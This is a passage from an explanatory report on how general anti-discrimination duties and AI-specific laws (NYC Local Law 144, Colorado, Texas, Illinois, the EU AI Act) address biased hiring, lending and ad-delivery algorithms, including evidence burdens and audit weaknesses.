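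The majority granted a declaration that left every past decision about Ewert in place. It said the service would have to study the tools to keep using them on Indigenous prisoners. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported that the service still placed Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other men, though that finding does not show how much these five tools contributed.

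### Who held the data

| Decision | Who brought it | What they could show | What they lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ruling on Meta (2025) | Two nonprofits | Skewed delivery of test ads | The workings of Meta's algorithm | Indirect discrimination; not binding |
| French ruling on Meta (2025) | Three nonprofits | Skewed delivery of job ads | The workings of Meta's algorithm | Indirect discrimination; recommendations only |
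| *Bridges* (2020) | A campaigner, with Liberty's support | The police had never tested the software for bias | The manufacturer's training data | Declaration |
| *Ewert* (2018) | A prisoner | The prison service had ignored known doubts | Research on the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners | Declaration on accuracy; equality claim failed |

None of the complainants could fully examine the system they challenged, so secret evidence is a problem outside the United States too. The outcomes depended on which side bore the burden of missing evidence. In the rulings on Meta, the company bore it. In *Bridges* and in Ewert's statutory claim, a public body lost because it had not investigated the tool it used. Ewert's equality claim failed, much as an American disparate-impact claim would, because he lacked figures that the other side was best placed to produce.

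Shifting the burden does not help someone who cannot first establish a presumption. The nonprofits could test Meta's system by buying ads, but nobody outside a bank can easily run its credit model. A 2025 Council of Europe report on algorithmic discrimination argues that governments should consider adapting the rules on presumptions and the burden of proof to AI. The same year, the EU withdrew a proposal that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and draw conclusions against those that refused.

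The difficulty of suing over an ad the plaintiff never saw seems specific to American law. Neuhtah Opiotennione's suit failed for lack of a personal injury, while the Dutch Institute accepted a complaint from two organizations that had not lost a job opportunity themselves. EU law has left room for such complaints since *Feryn* (2008), in which a Belgian equality body sued an employer who had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The EU court held that discrimination could exist without an identifiable victim.

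American law still offers stronger remedies. None of the four decisions abroad awarded money or ordered an organization to change its model, whereas Mary Louis's settlement with SafeRent included both a payment and changes to the company's model.

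## What do AI-specific laws add to the general duties?

The rulings on Meta's job ads, the police cameras in Cardiff and the Canadian risk scores all applied laws that do not mention AI. Since 2021, New York City, Colorado, Illinois, Texas and the EU have passed laws specifically for AI. Whether these laws were needed depends on how well the general duties work.

The general duties have the advantage of applying to any technology. Title VII covered language models as soon as employers used them to read résumés, without any action by Congress. It covers human recruiters in the same way, so an employer gains no legal advantage by replacing a recruiter with a model. Renaming the tool doesn't help either, because a court looks at whom the employer rejected and why. But an AI law needs a definition of AI, and companies can organize their work to stay outside it.

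The general duties are usually enforced only after the harm. Emigrant's loans to Black homeowners ended in 2009, but the borrowers' case did not end until January 2026. Someone also has to suspect that a model discriminates before suing over it. An employer that wants to comply has no numerical threshold to meet and no procedure that guarantees it won't be liable. Some harms, such as a chatbot advising women to ask for lower salaries than men, fall under no statute.

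### Setting a result or prescribing a method

Researchers who study regulation in fields such as pollution and building safety call a rule like the wheelchair ramp specification a design standard, and a rule that sets only the result a performance standard. The outcome-based duties in civil rights law are performance standards, though unusually vague ones.

Design standards can shut out better methods. Until 2022, US vehicle rules written around separate high and low beams kept out adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. Europe had allowed them long before. A company can also follow a design standard and miss its purpose. For example, a chatbot could meet every web accessibility requirement and still confuse a user with an intellectual disability.

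Performance standards fail when nobody measures the result in time. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that described what buildings had to achieve, such as keeping out water. Thousands of new homes leaked and rotted, and by the time owners noticed, many of the builders had gone out of business. Companies can also cheat the measurement. Volkswagen sold about 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Similarly, a vendor could tune a hiring model to pass the four-fifths rule at the cutoff an auditor uses, and rejected applicants could learn of the model's unequal effect only after the deadline for suing.

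In 2003 Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued for requiring companies to assess their own risks, act on them and keep records. They thought this would work best where companies differ too much for one design to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure results. Both conditions hold for hiring and lending models. HHS's rule on patient-care tools takes this approach, and so do most of the laws below. The danger is that companies will produce the paperwork without changing the model.

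| Law | Status in December 2026 | New ban on discrimination? | Main requirements | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | No | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice | A city agency |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | No | Notice, explanation, human review, records | The attorney general |
| Texas House Bill 149 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Hardly any | Notice from public bodies and health providers | The attorney general |
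| Illinois House Bill 3773 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In part | Notice to applicants and workers | A state agency and affected people |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Due to apply to hiring and credit from December 2, 2027 | No | Checks for bias before sale, records | National authorities |

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 forbids an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

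The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but the law does not require audits to cover age or disability. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, the law also sets no minimum for this ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, although it would give evidence to anyone who sued under Title VII. The law therefore adds a duty to test and disclose, and leaves older statutes to determine what is unlawful.

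The required measure can also miss a serious gap. When a tool gives each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 white and 500 Black people apply, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the average score of Black applicants is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 53% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants score above the median, so the audit ratio is 0.81. But if the employer interviews only the top scorers and sets a cutoff that 5% of white applicants pass, 2.9% of Black applicants pass and the ratio is 0.58.

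Few employers have published audits or notices under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer must commission an audit if it bases 60% of its decision on a model's score and 40% on an interview, but not if the percentages are reversed. Outsiders cannot see which weighting an employer uses. Under Title VII, an applicant could challenge the model's effect in either case.

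Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Most of the ratios were above 0.8, but 53% of the audits contained at least one below it. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. If all the missing applicants in an audit belonged to whichever group was being measured, which the researchers concede is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

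The audits also reveal little about individual employers, because the law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to include the same results. Some auditors used artificial test data instead, and at least one generated the scores at random, so its audit could not show how the tool treats people.

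Enforcement has been weak. State auditors counted at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city agency had found just one problem. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency, DLA Piper reports. The agency has since promised to handle complaints better and interview employers about their tools.

The law may have changed some behavior anyway. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using automated tools. That helps applicants only if whatever replaces the tools is fairer, and employers don't have to audit human recruiters.

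An employer with a bad ratio may save money by not publishing its audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost far more, and publishing gives the employer no protection from such a suit. A published audit could give a rejected applicant the selection rates that Derek Mobley has struggled to get, but the employers with the worst rates have the most reason not to publish.

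### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law was much more ambitious. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with what EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls "reservations". The law would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required users to assess each system's impact every year.

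Federal discrimination law does not require companies to test their algorithms carefully. Colorado's AI law would have let the attorney general act against careless testing before anyone was harmed. It also offered a defense, absent from the general duties, to companies that followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect, so it offers no evidence on whether a duty of care reduces discrimination. The legislature first delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

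The replacement drops that duty and the yearly assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. From January 2027 it requires the following:

- **Before the decision,** the company must tell people that it uses such technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
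- **Within 30 days of an unfavorable outcome,** it must describe in plain language what role the technology played and how to find out its name, its developer and the kinds of personal data used.
- **On request,** it must let the person correct wrong data and must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the system.
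- **For three years afterward,** it must keep the records needed to show that it complied.

These duties address some of the obstacles plaintiffs have faced. D.K., the deaf applicant whom Intuit turned down for promotion, suspected that HireVue's software had scored her interview, and both companies denied it. Under the new law, a Colorado applicant in her position should learn within 30 days whether software influenced the decision. She would not learn whether other deaf applicants had also fared badly, because the law does not require testing for unequal effects.

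The law also provides that developers as well as users may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. This would give an applicant in Colorado a firmer basis for suing a vendor than the word "agent" in Title VII, although a vendor could argue that the law only preserves whatever liability the vendor already had. Developers are not responsible for uses that they did not intend, advertise or agree to. In most cases, the law voids contracts that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other, which large vendors and employers often bargain over.

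Other parts of the law are weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. xAI's lawsuit could also delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

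The replacement also does not fill the gaps that the federal statutes leave around advertising and chatbots. It excludes advertising and search, and it excludes a general-purpose chatbot if the maker does not market it for these decisions and the terms of use forbid using it for them. The legislature also had to list exceptions for calculators, spell-checkers and some spreadsheets to keep ordinary software out, which no general discrimination statute needs to do.

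Insurance shows that an AI-specific law can sometimes fill a gap. None of the eight main federal civil rights statutes generally covers race discrimination in life or car insurance pricing. A 2021 Colorado statute created a new prohibition with an outcome-based test. It forbids insurers from using algorithms or outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate, and it defines unfair discrimination to include unequal effects that go beyond what the insurer's risks and costs justify.

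### Texas and Illinois

AI discrimination laws took effect in both Texas and Illinois on January 1, 2026, but the Texas law covers only intentional discrimination. It forbids developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent, according to the text in FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*. Insurers are mostly exempt, and federally insured banks comply if they follow banking law.

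Texas's ban on intentional discrimination with AI adds little, because the state already prohibited intentional discrimination, as the law firm Fisher Phillips observed before the governor signed the bill. The ban applies directly to developers, so it could help against one that deliberately built a filter to exclude a group. But the law gives rejected applicants no new evidence or legal claim, because private employers do not have to tell applicants that they use AI and individuals cannot sue under the law, according to ADP (2026).

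The AI law's sentence about disparate impact applies only to the section that contains it. The Texas employment statute still lets workers challenge unjustified disparate impact by race, color, sex, national origin, religion or disability (Public.Law, *Tex. Labor Code Section 21.122*). Age is not on that list. An employer that read only the AI law could wrongly conclude that Texas no longer restricts disparate impact in employment.

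Illinois instead amended its general Human Rights Act to make it a violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating on a protected ground. Inside Privacy (2026) describes the amendment as a clarification of the existing act. Its main practical value is that employees need not argue over whether the older wording covers a model's results. Affected people can file a charge or sue, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, an article for human resources managers.

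Illinois wrote the effects test into its law for AI from January 2026, but the broader act that does the same for other practices takes effect a year later. So in 2026 the law's wording was clearer for an applicant rejected by a model than for one rejected by a recruiter using the same criteria.

Illinois also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. This rule works like a design standard, because an applicant can point to the input itself. But if the model gets the same information from commute length or the name of a high school, only the ban on discriminatory effects would help the applicant.

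Illinois employers must notify people when they use AI in employment decisions, but the statute does not specify what the notice must contain. In May 2026 the state's human rights agency proposed rules under which employers would have to name the product and its developer, the decision it influences and the data it collects. The rules would have covered any AI that "influences or facilitates" a decision, so employers could not have avoided them by giving a tool's output less weight, as they can under New York's law. On June 2 the agency withdrew the rules to consult other state agencies and set no new date, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Until it issues rules, employers have a binding duty with little detail, which companies often complain is also true of the general duties.

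### The EU's rules on bias

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI used in hiring, education and credit as high-risk. Its Article 10 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to examine the system's data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not redefine discrimination or set a limit on unequal results, so a rejected applicant would still rely on the ban on indirect discrimination. The Act adds a duty for the provider to look for bias before selling the system, which resembles the duty that Colorado abandoned.

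These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27 moved the date for hiring and credit systems to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. A duty to use good methods is hard to apply until someone has described those methods. Meanwhile, the older ban on indirect discrimination still applies to the same systems.

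The amendment also addresses the difficulty of measuring bias without data on race. EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. *Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allows a company to use the restricted data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

Suppose a developer in Germany suspects that its résumé model underrates applicants of Turkish origin. It may record the ethnic origin of a sample of applicants only if other data, including artificial data, would not reveal the problem. It must restrict access to these records, not share them with other parties, and write down why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or no longer has grounds to keep them, so the best evidence may no longer exist when an applicant sues.

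The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI. For them it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 4a therefore allows a German employer that buys the résumé model to test it on its own applicants but does not require the test.
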